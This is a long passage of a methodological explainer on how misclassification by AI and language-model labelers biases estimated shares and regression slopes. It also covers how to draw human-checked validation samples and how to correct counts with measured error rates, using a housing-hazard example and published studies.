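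Farahat's job ads show both patterns in one dataset. He sorted the ads into ten equal groups by how likely the language model was to flag ads of that industry, experience level and type of work. In the lowest group, the model wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the jobs that employers had not marked as remote, but those errors made up 38% of the flagged ads. In the highest group, wrong flags made up 7% of the flagged ads, and 26% of the unflagged ads were remote.

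A correct total does not protect the slope. When false alarms and misses are equal in number, the loss is:

fraction of the slope lost = false alarms as a fraction of all items ÷ (true share × (1 − true share))

The coder with evenly divided errors got the total number of hazards exactly right, but it has 1,640 false alarms in 100,000 reports. Its errors reduce the slope by 0.0164 ÷ 0.0384, or 43%.

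Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, cite evidence that classifiers with error rates below 1% can still bias regressions substantially. If a category holds 2.5% of items, and a coder's false alarms and misses each amount to 0.4% of all items, the coder is 99.2% accurate but shrinks the estimated slope by 16%. Christensen and colleagues, like Battaglia and colleagues, divide both kinds of error by all items, which makes the misses look small even though the coder in this example misses 16% of the category's members.

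In one case, the coder's errors make the slope too steep instead of too shallow. This happens when the agency turns the labels into neighborhood shares and then uses those shares to explain an outcome, because the errors shrink the differences between neighborhoods. If each neighborhood has enough reports to make sampling noise negligible, the estimated slope is 1 ÷ 0.87 times the true slope, or about 15% too steep.

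### The label as a control

Labeling errors in a control variable bias the other coefficients, even if nobody reports the control's own coefficient, because a mislabeled control fails to hold constant what it is supposed to.

Suppose repair crews visited half of the hazardous buildings and a tenth of the others, and that the visits had no effect on complaints. Hazardous buildings produce five complaints a year and the others produce one. Visited buildings then average 0.60 more complaints a year than unvisited ones, only because crews visited hazardous buildings more often. This distortion, in which a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, is called confounding.

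Controlling for the correct hazard labels eliminates the difference. Controlling for the AI labels leaves a difference of 0.32 and so removes less than half of the confounding. Among the buildings that the coder flagged, 86% of those visited really have a hazard, compared with 41% of those not visited. The regression treats all flagged buildings as equally hazardous and attributes the extra complaints to the visits. If the visits had prevented 0.3 complaints per building, the program would appear to have no effect.

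The direction of the bias depends on which buildings the crews visit. If the crews had avoided hazardous buildings, the same labels would have made useless visits look helpful. More generally, Battaglia and colleagues prove that in a linear regression, the coefficient on a perfectly measured variable is biased whenever that variable is correlated with a mislabeled one that affects the outcome.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives an early demonstration using Perspective, a classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. On 448,000 comments from news sites, Perspective's labels matched human labels 92% of the time. One regression used toxicity, the number of likes and the interaction of the two to predict whether a comment disclosed the writer's racial or ethnic identity. It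 detected a direct relationship between likes and disclosure with the human labels but not with Perspective's. Errors in the toxicity variable would therefore have led an analyst to the wrong conclusion about likes.

### Errors that follow the outcome or another variable

Labeling errors pull a least-squares slope toward zero if the regression has a single explanatory variable, the errors depend only on the true category, and the coder does better than chance. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that many researchers have taken this as a general rule and regarded labeling errors as a conservative bias. The rule fails when the errors are related to another variable in the analysis.

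A short example in Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, shows why. The paper is about language models that simulate survey participants, but the algebra is the same for labels. A researcher regresses donations on political affiliation, coded as 0 or 1, with half of the people in each group. The model supplies the donation amounts. It overstates them by δ/2 on average in group 1 and understates them by δ/2 in group 0, so its errors average zero overall. The estimated slope is:

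estimated slope = true slope + covariance of affiliation and error ÷ variance of affiliation

Affiliation is 1 for half of the people and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 1/4. Its covariance with the error is the average of affiliation times error, which is 1/2 × δ/2 = δ/4, minus the product of the two averages, which is zero. The slope therefore shifts by (δ/4) ÷ (1/4) = δ.

Suppose group 1 actually gives 3 dollars less than group 0, and the model's estimates are 2 dollars too high for group 1 and 2 dollars too low for group 0. Then δ is 4, and the regression estimate has group 1 giving 1 dollar more. Unlike attenuation, this shift does not depend on the size of the true effect, so it can produce an estimated difference where none exists. The false gap of 1.92 points between two districts with equal hazard rates arose in the same way.

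Perspective was more likely to label a comment toxic by mistake if the comment disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity, though the correlation was only 0.12. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues used toxicity as the regression outcome, the estimated effect of likes was small and negative with the AI labels, but there was no such effect with the human labels. In a separate simulation, a coder was 74% accurate and its labels had a correlation of only −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the true variables did not explain, yet the uncorrected slope had the wrong sign.

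Their review of 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 suggests that researchers then paid little attention to the problem. Although 85% of the studies reported scores such as precision or recall, only 19% mentioned that misclassification might introduce measurement error, and only one corrected for it.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) repeats published analyses with language-model labels. In one dataset, 48% of the labels were wrong, mostly on the political party variable, and the uncorrected coefficient had the wrong sign. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a test in which researchers used AI to label the policy areas of 10,000 US Congress bills, then regressed those labels on each sponsor's party, ideology and chamber. The test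 statistics changed in size, significance and even sign depending on the model and the prompt. Error rates that are equal across sponsors can only shrink a slope, so a change of sign suggests either that the errors vary with the sponsor or that the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

When the label is the explanatory variable, the danger is that the items a coder gets wrong have unusual outcomes. Farahat calls such errors selective. The remote jobs his model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught in the same group of ads. The model caught short ads that announced remote work near the top but missed long ads that mentioned it once, and the longer ads were for better-paid jobs. These misses affect both sides of the comparison, because they remove well-paid remote jobs from the flagged group and add them to the comparison group.

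Farahat splits the resulting bias into parts. In the tenth of ads where remote work was rarest, the true pay gap between remote and other jobs was 0.42 on a logarithmic scale, where small differences are close to percentages. Mixing the two groups cut the estimated gap to 0.25, and the selective misses cut it further to 0.11. Well-paid jobs among the apparent false alarms raised it to 0.14. In the tenth where remote work was most common, the true gap was 0.05 but the estimate was −0.04, so remote jobs seemed to pay less.

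### Right width, wrong center

Researchers usually report a slope with a confidence interval. Battaglia and colleagues found that when the labels contain errors and the error rate stays fixed as the dataset grows, this interval eventually almost never contains the true slope, just as with the agency's share of hazards. That result is of little use for a dataset of ordinary size, in which both bias and sampling error matter.

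They therefore studied an imagined series of ever larger datasets labeled by ever better coders. False alarms, as a fraction of all items, shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. The standard error shrinks at the same rate, so neither source of error comes to dominate. The balance between them depends on one number:

κ = √(number of items) × false alarms as a fraction of all items

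If κ is close to zero, the researcher can treat the labels as true. If κ is larger, the estimates vary as much from sample to sample as they would with correct labels, but around the wrong value, so the usual confidence interval is centered in the wrong place even though its width is about right. An agency that labels 100 times as many items would need to cut its false alarm rate to a tenth to keep κ the same.

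How often the 95% interval contains the true slope depends on the ratio of the bias to the standard error. In the repair-cost example, the bias is about 1,800. Suppose the standard error is also 1,800 with 500 reports. The interval then contains the true slope about 83% of the time. With 2,000 reports, the standard error falls to 900 and the interval contains the true slope about 49% of the time. With 8,000 reports, it does so about 2% of the time.

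Economists had long worried about a different problem with estimated variables. If all the estimated values depend on one quantity that the researcher estimated first, an error in that quantity affects every item at once. The slope then varies more from sample to sample than the usual standard error reflects, but its center stays in place. A wider interval accounts for that extra variation, but it can't correct for separate mistakes on individual items, because those shift the center.

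Battaglia and colleagues checked the prediction on a study that linked how chief executives use their time to how their firms perform. They repeated the analysis with only 10% of the information on each executive, which made the measure of behavior much noisier. The gap between the uncorrected estimate and one that modeled the measurement error grew markedly, while the widths of the two intervals stayed similar.

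The theorem applies only to coders with few errors, and the housing coder makes too many for its labels to qualify as an explanatory variable. It flags 6.48% of buildings when only 4% have a hazard, and the larger flagged group makes the interval about a fifth narrower than correct labels would. The theorem also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the controls and to the unexplained part of the outcome. In a regression with an intercept, this implies that false alarms and misses are about equal in number, but they were far from equal for Farahat's language model.

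If the assumptions fail, the bias can be larger or smaller than the theorem predicts, or in the opposite direction. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and others in which labels with 90% accuracy led to a bias of about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Whose effect the regression reports

The calculations so far assume one true slope for everyone, but remote work may raise pay in one industry and make no difference in another. Farahat's paper shows how AI labels affect a second problem, which exists even when every label is right. Economists call a yes/no variable a treatment when they want to know its effect, and here the treatment is remote work.

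Suppose two industries, software and hospitals, have equal numbers of jobs. In software, half of the jobs are remote, and they pay 5% more than the non-remote ones. In hospitals, 2% are remote, and they pay 40% more. The average pay gain is about 6% across the jobs that are remote now and about 28% across the jobs that are not. A regression that controls for industry gives about 7.5%, because it weights each industry by the remote share times the non-remote share. Software gets most of the weight because it has many jobs of both kinds to compare.

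This follows a general pattern that the economist Tymon Słoczyński described in 2022. The regression slope is a weighted average of the effect on treated items and the effect on untreated ones, and the smaller group's effect gets the larger weight. In the LinkedIn data, employers marked 13% of jobs as remote, and the effect for those jobs gets 81% of the weight. The slope was therefore 0.150 on the log scale, close to the 0.140 for remote jobs and well below the 0.214 for the rest. A government that wanted to know how pay would change if more jobs became remote would need the 0.214 figure. Even that figure is only a pay gap, not an effect of remote work, unless remote and other jobs in the same group are otherwise comparable.

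The language model's labels biased the estimate in two ways. They shrank the pay gaps, which caused about 80% of the bias. They also missed 55% of remote jobs, which made the remote group look about half its real size and raised the weight on that group's effect from 81% to 92%. This change in weights caused the other 20%.

Farahat then altered the labels, using the employers' entries as the truth, to find out which errors mattered.

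| Labels used in the regression | Estimated pay gap (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Employers' entries | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, false alarms removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses in each group of ads, chosen at random | 0.128 |

Removing the false alarms made the estimate slightly worse, but removing the misses eliminated the bias. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

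However, the employers' entries are an imperfect standard. When Farahat checked a sample of the ads, 86% of the apparent false alarms were described as remote in the text. Of the apparent misses, only 27% said in the text that the job was remote, and 51% did not mention the work arrangement, so a better language model could not have found those jobs from the text alone. Many of them did have a clue in another field, where the employer gave the location only as "United States".

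The result also comes from one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and one set of ads. Farahat works out when it should hold elsewhere. If 3% of items are treated and the coder misses half of them at random, misses cause half of the bias only when they outnumber false alarms by about 33 to 1, so false alarms usually do more harm. But if the outcomes of missed and caught items differ by half the size of the true effect, in the direction seen in the job ads, misses cause half of the bias at a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1. An analyst cannot tell which case applies from the two error rates alone, because they don't include the outcomes of the mislabeled items.

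## Drawing the human-checked sample

The housing agency can measure its coder's error rates by having people label some of the reports. Those rates hold for all 100,000 reports only if the agency picks the reports at random and the people work independently of the coder. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the target quantity and write the labeling rules.
2. Freeze the model and the prompt.
3. List every item that belongs in the total.
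4. Draw items at random and record each item's sampling probability, the known chance that the draw picks it.
5. Have people label the drawn items without showing them the AI labels.
6. Keep these items out of all prompt tuning.

### Fixing the target, the rules and the coder

The labeling rules, or codebook, define what counts as a serious hazard. If they leave a point open, such as whether a broken smoke alarm counts, a human and the AI coder may disagree because they use different definitions, not because either made an error. Someone could also settle the point afterwards in whichever way makes the AI coder look more accurate.

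Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, estimates how much of the $126.4 billion in private grants to US colleges and universities in tax years 2020–2024 was for research. The estimate relies on the short purpose statements donors write on their tax forms, so it covers dollars whose stated purpose is research under the codebook, not what universities spent on research. To set the reference labels, three people read each sampled text independently, then resolved their disagreements together.

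Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide before labeling how much agreement with the reference labels they need, based on how the labels will be used. For the agency, this means deciding how large an error in the split of the fund it can accept.

Next, the agency should settle on a model and prompt, because error rates apply only to the combination they were measured on. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Rearranging the clauses of the question changed how often the model chose a given plan by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Companies that host models can also change them without notice. The agency should therefore record the exact version and label all reports, including those it will check, in one run. Otherwise,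 the error rates it measures on the checked reports might not apply to the rest.

### Listing and drawing the items

The list must include items that a filter removed before the AI coder saw them. If the agency first dropped all reports without certain keywords, any hazards in the dropped reports would also be misses, and a sample of the remaining reports would not reveal them.

The sample design should account for repeated texts. In Koomullil's data, the single word "Education" is the full text of 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Mislabeling it would do more damage than thousands of errors on other texts. Koomullil therefore sampled distinct texts, gave those covering more grant money a higher chance of selection, and included some of the largest with certainty.

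A random draw avoids the bias of convenience samples, such as reports staff have already reread for other reasons. Suppose the agency reuses reports that tenants had complained about. Even the harmless ones describe many minor faults, and the coder wrongly flags 8% of these reports. The agency would then estimate 7,680 false alarms among 96,000 harmless reports, which is more than the 6,480 reports the coder flagged in total.

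Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested a similar problem on 46,418 records of house prices. They made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to enter the checked sample, then estimated how price relates to income and other variables. Every method they tried was biased, including one that ignored the predictions and used only true prices. The bias generally grew with the imbalance. The agency should record each item's chance of selection when it draws the sample, so that an analyst can correct such an imbalance by weighting.

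### Hiding the AI label

Human checks are less reliable if people see the AI coder's answer first, because they tend to accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in quotes from community conversations, some unaided and some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People largely took the suggestions, which changed how often each theme appeared. The models scored significantly better against these assisted labels than against labels from unaided people.

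The suggestions did not save time. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The themes were subjective, and people had agreed on them only moderately, so the effect may be weaker where the right label is obvious.

If the agency's checkers accepted half of the coder's false alarms as correct, the coder's measured false positive rate would fall from 0.03 to 0.015, and the agency would overlook 1,440 of the 2,880 false alarms. This is a reason to be wary of a shortcut that Fang and colleagues list, in which a strong language model drafts the reference labels and people verify them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about writers from texts in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment. This order is safer because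 it kept a set of independent labels, and annotators could still use the model's output to find cases they had overlooked.

### Keeping the sample out of prompt tuning

Most users try several prompts and keep the best one. The coder then looks better than it is on the items used to choose the prompt, because the winning prompt scored well on them partly by luck. Suppose the agency tries 20 prompts on 1,000 harmless reports, and each prompt's actual false positive rate is 0.03. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would have a measured rate of about 0.02 on average. The agency would then expect 1,920 false alarms instead of 2,880. Real prompts for one model tend to fail on the same reports, so the effect is usually smaller.

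Reuse does far more damage when the checked items also train the coder. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and measured it on the house-price data. They trained a standard machine-learning model to predict prices and used its predictions in a regression. They then corrected the result with prediction-powered inference, a method that uses the prediction errors found in checked items. In one version, the 1,000 checked items were also half of the training data. In the other, the model trained only on 1,000 separate items. The 90% intervals contained the true value this often in 200 runs:

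| Coefficient | Checked items also used for training | Checked items kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 47% | 90% |
| Income | 51% | 94% |
| Night lights | 54% | 89% |
| Road length | 88% | 96.5% |

A model fits its training items more closely than new ones, so its errors on them are misleadingly small. The double-dipped intervals were only about a third as wide as those from the 1,000 true prices alone. Coverage improved as the checked items became a smaller part of the training data. It was 70% to 93% with 4,600 separate training items and back above 90% with 23,000. Prompt tuning adapts a coder to particular items much less than training does, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for the agency.

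The remedy is to draw two samples. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which uses a language model to find psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, put 70% of its human-labeled responses in a development set and 30% in a test set. The team chose its thresholds on the development set and used the test set only for the final evaluation. It also kept related examples in the same set, so that near-copies could not end up in both. The housing agency should likewise keep reports on the same building in one sample. If the agency changes the prompt because of a poor result on the final check, the checked reports have become tuning data and it has to draw new ones.

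### How many checks pin down an error rate

The standard error of an error rate depends on how many relevant items people have checked:

standard error = √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of items checked)

The false positive rate is estimated from the items that fall outside the category according to their reference labels. With 1,000 such items, an estimated rate of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.005. The table gives 95% intervals from Wilson's formula, which works well for small rates. It also gives the range of false alarms that each interval implies among the agency's 96,000 harmless reports.

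| Harmless reports checked | False positives found | 95% interval for the rate | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1,000 to 8,100 |
| 300 | 9 | 1.6% to 5.6% | 1,500 to 5,400 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2,000 to 4,100 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 2.6% to 3.5% | 2,500 to 3,400 |

Even after 1,000 checks, the number of false alarms is uncertain by about 1,000 in either direction, a quarter of the 4,000 real hazards.

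If people check 300 randomly chosen harmless reports and find no false positives, the coder's false positive rate could still be near 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on the error rate after finding zero errors is 3 divided by the number checked.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a check of reference labels that a language model had helped make for clinical-trial documents. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 labels with the lowest confidence and all 24 of a random sample from the rest. The paper estimates from this that the labels are about as accurate as fully manual ones. But finding no errors in a random sample of 24 is consistent with an error rate of up to 12% in the labels it was drawn from.

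Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, checked a filter in a similar way. A language model had kept 25,974 of 277,902 German TikTok comments and discarded the rest as unrelated to immigration. GPT-5.2 labeled 5,651 of the kept comments as hostile to immigrants, then found no hostile comments among 500 discarded ones. By the rule of thumb, up to 0.6% of the discarded comments could still be hostile, or about 1,500 comments, more than a quarter of the number found. Missing that many may matter little for training classifiers, which was the team's goal, but it could seriously distort a count. Hakimi and colleagues point out that a human check would be stronger evidence.

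### Rare categories and separate groups

A random sample of 1,042 reports would contain about 1,000 harmless ones and 42 hazards. The sensitivity estimate would then have a standard error of 0.046, nearly nine times that of the false positive rate. But because hazards are rare, misestimating the sensitivity by one standard error would change the predicted measured share by only 0.2 percentage points, while misestimating the false positive rate by one standard error would change it by 0.5 points.

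The agency needs more checked negatives when the category is rarer. Suppose only 0.1% of reports describe a hazard and the coder has a false positive rate of 0.1%. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the true share, people would have to check about 25,000 harmless reports drawn at random. Few agencies could check that many, and they would do better to concentrate checks on flagged reports.

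Every group in a comparison needs its own human-checked sample, large enough to detect differences in error rates between groups. In the earlier example, the false positive rate was 0.02 in district A and 0.04 in district B. If humans check 500 harmless reports in each district, an ordinary significance test would detect this difference only 46% of the time, compared with 96% if they check 2,000 in each. A nonsignificant difference in a small sample therefore does not prove that the rates are equal.

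Checking each group separately quickly becomes expensive. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* reports that sampling from every subdivision of its corpus would have required 1,000 checks in each of 1,441 groups, or about 1.4 million in total. The agency should separately check only the groups that its decision compares.

These groups can also be defined by features of the text, as well as by place or period. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines how toxicity spreads in online conversations. Language models' labels distorted the patterns, for example by making toxicity appear to escalate where comments addressed someone as "you". Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal this distortion. The paper recommends sampling by the structure under study, which in this case would include how people address one another.

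### Percentages are the wrong kind of rule

Camuffo and colleagues say that experts typically need to label 5–10% of a corpus to correct a regression. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites simulations suggesting that about 1% is enough to validate a classifier if human coders agree well, and its team labeled 1,000 election-related posts. Neither percentage suits both very small and very large corpora.

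In a corpus of 2,000 housing reports, a 5% sample is 100 reports, with about four hazards among them. The standard error of the false positive rate would be 1.7 percentage points, more than half the rate itself. For the nearly 600 million job ads that Hansen and colleagues analyzed, a 5% sample would be almost 30 million ads. Precision depends mostly on the number of items checked, so 1,000 checks give practically the same precision in a corpus of 100,000 as in one of 100 million. For the same number of checks, the standard error is only about 2.5% smaller when they cover 5% of the corpus than when they cover a negligible fraction.

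The linguists' pipeline bases the sample size on the desired margin of error instead. For an expected accuracy of 96% and a margin of one percentage point, the standard formula gives about 1,475 items, or slightly fewer after an adjustment for corpus size. The number barely changes as the corpus grows, so it is about 3% of a corpus of 50,000 but 1% of a corpus of 150,000. The agency should also start from a margin of error, but it should apply the formula to each error rate in each group it compares rather than to accuracy, because a random 1,475 housing reports would include only about 59 hazards. The number of checks needed for a corrected total also depends on the correction method.

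Fixed minimums have the opposite weakness, because they don't depend on what the sample is for. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for testing whether a language model can replace human annotators. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, although the test statistic kept changing. Estimating an error rate takes more precision than a pass-or-fail verdict, and 100 random housing reports would contain only about four hazards.

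Koomullil's sample of 651 texts was 0.5% of the 121,070 distinct texts. Even with such a small sample, changing the human reader moved the estimated total by 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. Checking more texts would have done little to reduce that disagreement between readers.

### Choosing which items to check

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes the most common way to combine people and language models, in which the model labels everything and people review the items with low confidence scores. This can improve labels cheaply, but it cannot measure error rates, because nobody reviews the mistakes that received high confidence scores.

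Such mistakes can be common. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic scores for whether cited evidence supports an AI system's answer. For one system, the top tenth of answers had scores close to 1, but human judges found only 77% of them supported.

Reviewing only the items on which several models disagree also misses errors that the models share. In Koomullil's sample, three language models all differed from the reference label on 3.8% of texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Koomullil could detect these shared errors because the sample also included texts on which the models agreed.

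A sound design gives every item some chance of selection. The most basic design is simple random sampling, in which all items have the same chance. The results need no weights, and researchers can use the sample to answer questions they hadn't planned for. But the sample will contain few items from a rare category and may contain hardly any from a small district.

Sampling within groups solves the second problem. The agency draws a separate sample from each district, which guarantees the number of checks in each. If it samples the same fraction of every district, city-wide results still need no weights.

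The groups can also be bands of the AI coder's scores. Liu and colleagues tested this on human preferences between AI answers, drawing the same fraction from each of ten bands. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 7% to 62% larger without the bands. They recommend this design as a starting point. Fewer bands work better when there are few checks. In one case, 100 checks spread over 40 bands left 30 bands with only two checks each.

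Oversampling predicted positives suits rare categories because it finds many true cases and false alarms with few checks. The agency still has to check unflagged reports to find the misses, and then weight the results. If it checked 500 flagged and 500 unflagged reports, it would find about 278 hazards and 222 false alarms among the flagged reports, and two hazards among the unflagged ones. The unweighted false positive rate would be 31% and the unweighted sensitivity 99%. Each checked flagged report represents about 13 reports and each unflagged one 187, and weighting by these numbers recovers the true rates, a 3% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity. The estimated number of misses is still imprecise, because one missed hazard more or less in the sample changes it by 187.

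Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the reference labels across categories, which causes the same distortion if the analyst forgets to apply the weights. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also sampled rare cases on purpose. It reports 92.4% agreement between the model and a human annotator, but states that this figure describes the targeted sample, not the population.

Newer methods vary each text's chance of selection more finely. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) send items to human labelers in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after one or more models have made predictions. This can narrow the confidence interval, but only if the uncertainty scores reflect real errors. When Liu and colleagues allocated checks by the scores' apparent uncertainty, the rule helped for 13 of the 19 systems. For one of the others, the band in which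 only 77% of answers were supported received 5 checks instead of 25, and the mean squared error rose by 72%. Koomullil found that intervals contained the true total too rarely when some sampling probabilities were close to zero, and that setting a minimum probability for every text improved coverage. The agency should set a minimum if it lets the coder's confidence guide the draw.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives up unbiasedness for a smaller typical error. The method draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the model's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them in the full set. People then label that subset. Compared with a single random sample, this reduced the average error by 18.7% when estimating how well a model's scores agree with human scores, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels. The method suits a team deciding whether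 a model is reliable enough to use. For a published share or a budget, an ordinary random sample is safer, because picking one subset out of 20 changes each item's chance of selection, and standard corrections don't account for that change.

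## Correcting with measured error rates

The agency can estimate its coder's sensitivity and false positive rate from a random sample of human-checked reports. It can then use these two rates to solve the measured-share formula for the true share and estimate the true number of hazards.

### Solving for the true share

The housing coder's measured share is 3% plus 0.87 times the true share, so subtracting 3% and dividing by 0.87 recovers the true share. In general:

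true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests. Machine-learning researchers call it adjusted count.

| District | Measured share | Minus 3% | Divided by 0.87 | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.74% | 1.74% | 2.00% | 1,000 |
| B | 8.22% | 5.22% | 6.00% | 3,000 |

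The repair fund now splits correctly, with 2.5 million for A and 7.5 million for B. The correction lowers both measured shares here, but it would raise any measured share above 23.1%, where this coder's false alarms and misses cancel.

### How precise the corrected share is

The example comes out exactly because it uses the coder's real error rates. An agency has only estimates of them, and any mistake in the estimates carries over to the corrected share. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, a blog post from the job site, derives an approximate variance with the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line close to the estimates:

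variance of corrected share ≈ [variance of measured share + true share² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − true share)² × variance of false positive rate] ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)²

Suppose people check 1,042 random reports from the whole city, of which 1,000 are harmless and 42 describe a hazard. If the estimated error rates match the true rates, the corrected share is 4% with a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 5.3%. This interval is about eight times as wide as the uncorrected one around 6.48%, but it is centered on the true share. Uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for 87% of the variance, so checking more harmless reports would narrow the interval most.

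The split of the fund is uncertain too. If the estimated false positive rate were 2.5% instead of 3%, district B would get 7.2 million, and if it were 3.5%, B would get 7.9 million. Both are much closer to the correct 7.5 million than the uncorrected 6.3 million is.

However, the agency could use the human labels alone. The share of hazards among the 1,042 checked reports has a standard error of 0.61 points, slightly smaller than that of the corrected share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows when the corrected share is more precise. If the coder is equally accurate on members and non-members of a category, that accuracy must exceed about 85% when the category holds half of all items. When the category holds 4% of items, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 97%.

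Indeed used this correction to estimate what share of its poor job recommendations it could fix with information its system could already represent. A language model labeled about 4,000 records and classed 56.4% as fixable. People checked about 100 of those records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a false positive rate of 22.2%. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimate to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If those 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given an interval half as wide, about 9 points either side of the estimate. Indeed used the corrected estimate to support a decision to proceed, but did not treat it as a precise threshold.

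The correction is more useful when an agency can reuse the error rates, for instance on each month's new reports. An agency that used only human labels would need to label a new sample every month.

The variance formula can understate uncertainty when samples are small. If people found no false positives among 300 harmless reports, the formula would treat the false positive rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate before computing the interval.

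A bootstrap, which recomputes an estimate on many artificial samples, can replace the variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. On a set of 164 pairs checked by humans, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its false positive rate was 0.032. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled the papers, redrew both error rates at random to account for the uncertainty from the small checked set, and applied the correction. Resampling whole papers matters because pairs of comments on the same paper are not independent.

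### Small denominators and rare categories

The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so it magnifies every error when the coder barely separates members from non-members. Indeed simulated three coders on 50,000 records with a true share of 30%. The variance formula gives these standard errors for its set-up, in which half of the checked records are true members:

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Denominator | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
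|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4 points | 1 point |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 9 points | 3 points |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 54 points | 17 points |

Even 1,000 checks leave the weakest coder nearly useless for estimating a share.

The correction is unreliable for rare categories even when its denominator is far from zero. If only 0.1% of housing reports described a hazard, the measured share would be 3.09%, almost all of it false alarms. If we estimated the false positive rate from 1,000 harmless reports, the estimate would exceed 3.09% about 45% of the time, which would make the corrected share negative.

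Analysts usually replace a negative share with zero. This is sensible for a single estimate, but it makes an average of many estimates too high, because it reduces only the errors that make estimates too low. In this example, the average after these replacements would be about 0.3%, three times the true share. An agency that averages or adds up many corrected estimates should keep the negative ones until it has computed the average or total.

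A better remedy is to narrow the material before the AI labels it. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, looked for mentions of a pregnant person in 5,018,079 police reports of Texas road crashes. Only about one report in a thousand contains such a mention, so a false positive rate of 0.1% across the full collection would produce about 5,000 false positives, nearly as many as the real cases.

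Rafe and Das therefore used a keyword search to pick out 6,840 reports and applied the correction only within this group, where a false positive rate of 0.1% would add one or two false cases. A model confirmed 5,333 of these reports. It also read 499,306 of the reports outside the group to estimate what the search had missed. The final count was 5,467, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577. Correcting labeling errors cannot add pregnancies that officers did not write down, and Rafe and Das estimate that the reports mention about 3% of the pregnant drivers one would expect in crashes.

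The formula also fails when the coder flags nothing. In one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI check for defects in the work of customer-facing agents found none. The formula then gives a negative number if the false positive rate is above zero, and otherwise gives zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a rate near zero from such a check is uninformative about the true rate. That conclusion is too strong if the sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of 0.2, finding no defects in 1,000 items would still limit the true rate to about 1.5%.

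### Several categories

The correction extends to any number of categories. Suppose the agency also counts minor defects, and a human-checked sample shows how the coder labels each kind of report:

| | True: serious hazard | True: minor defect | True: no defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled serious hazard | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Labeled minor defect | 8% | 80% | 5% |
| Labeled no defect | 2% | 10% | 95% |

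If the true shares are 4%, 30% and 66%, the measured shares are 6.6%, 27.6% and 65.8%. Each row of the table gives one equation. The first is 6.6% = 0.90 × serious + 0.10 × minor. Solving the three equations together recovers the true shares. In matrix notation:

true shares = inverse of the error-rate matrix × measured shares

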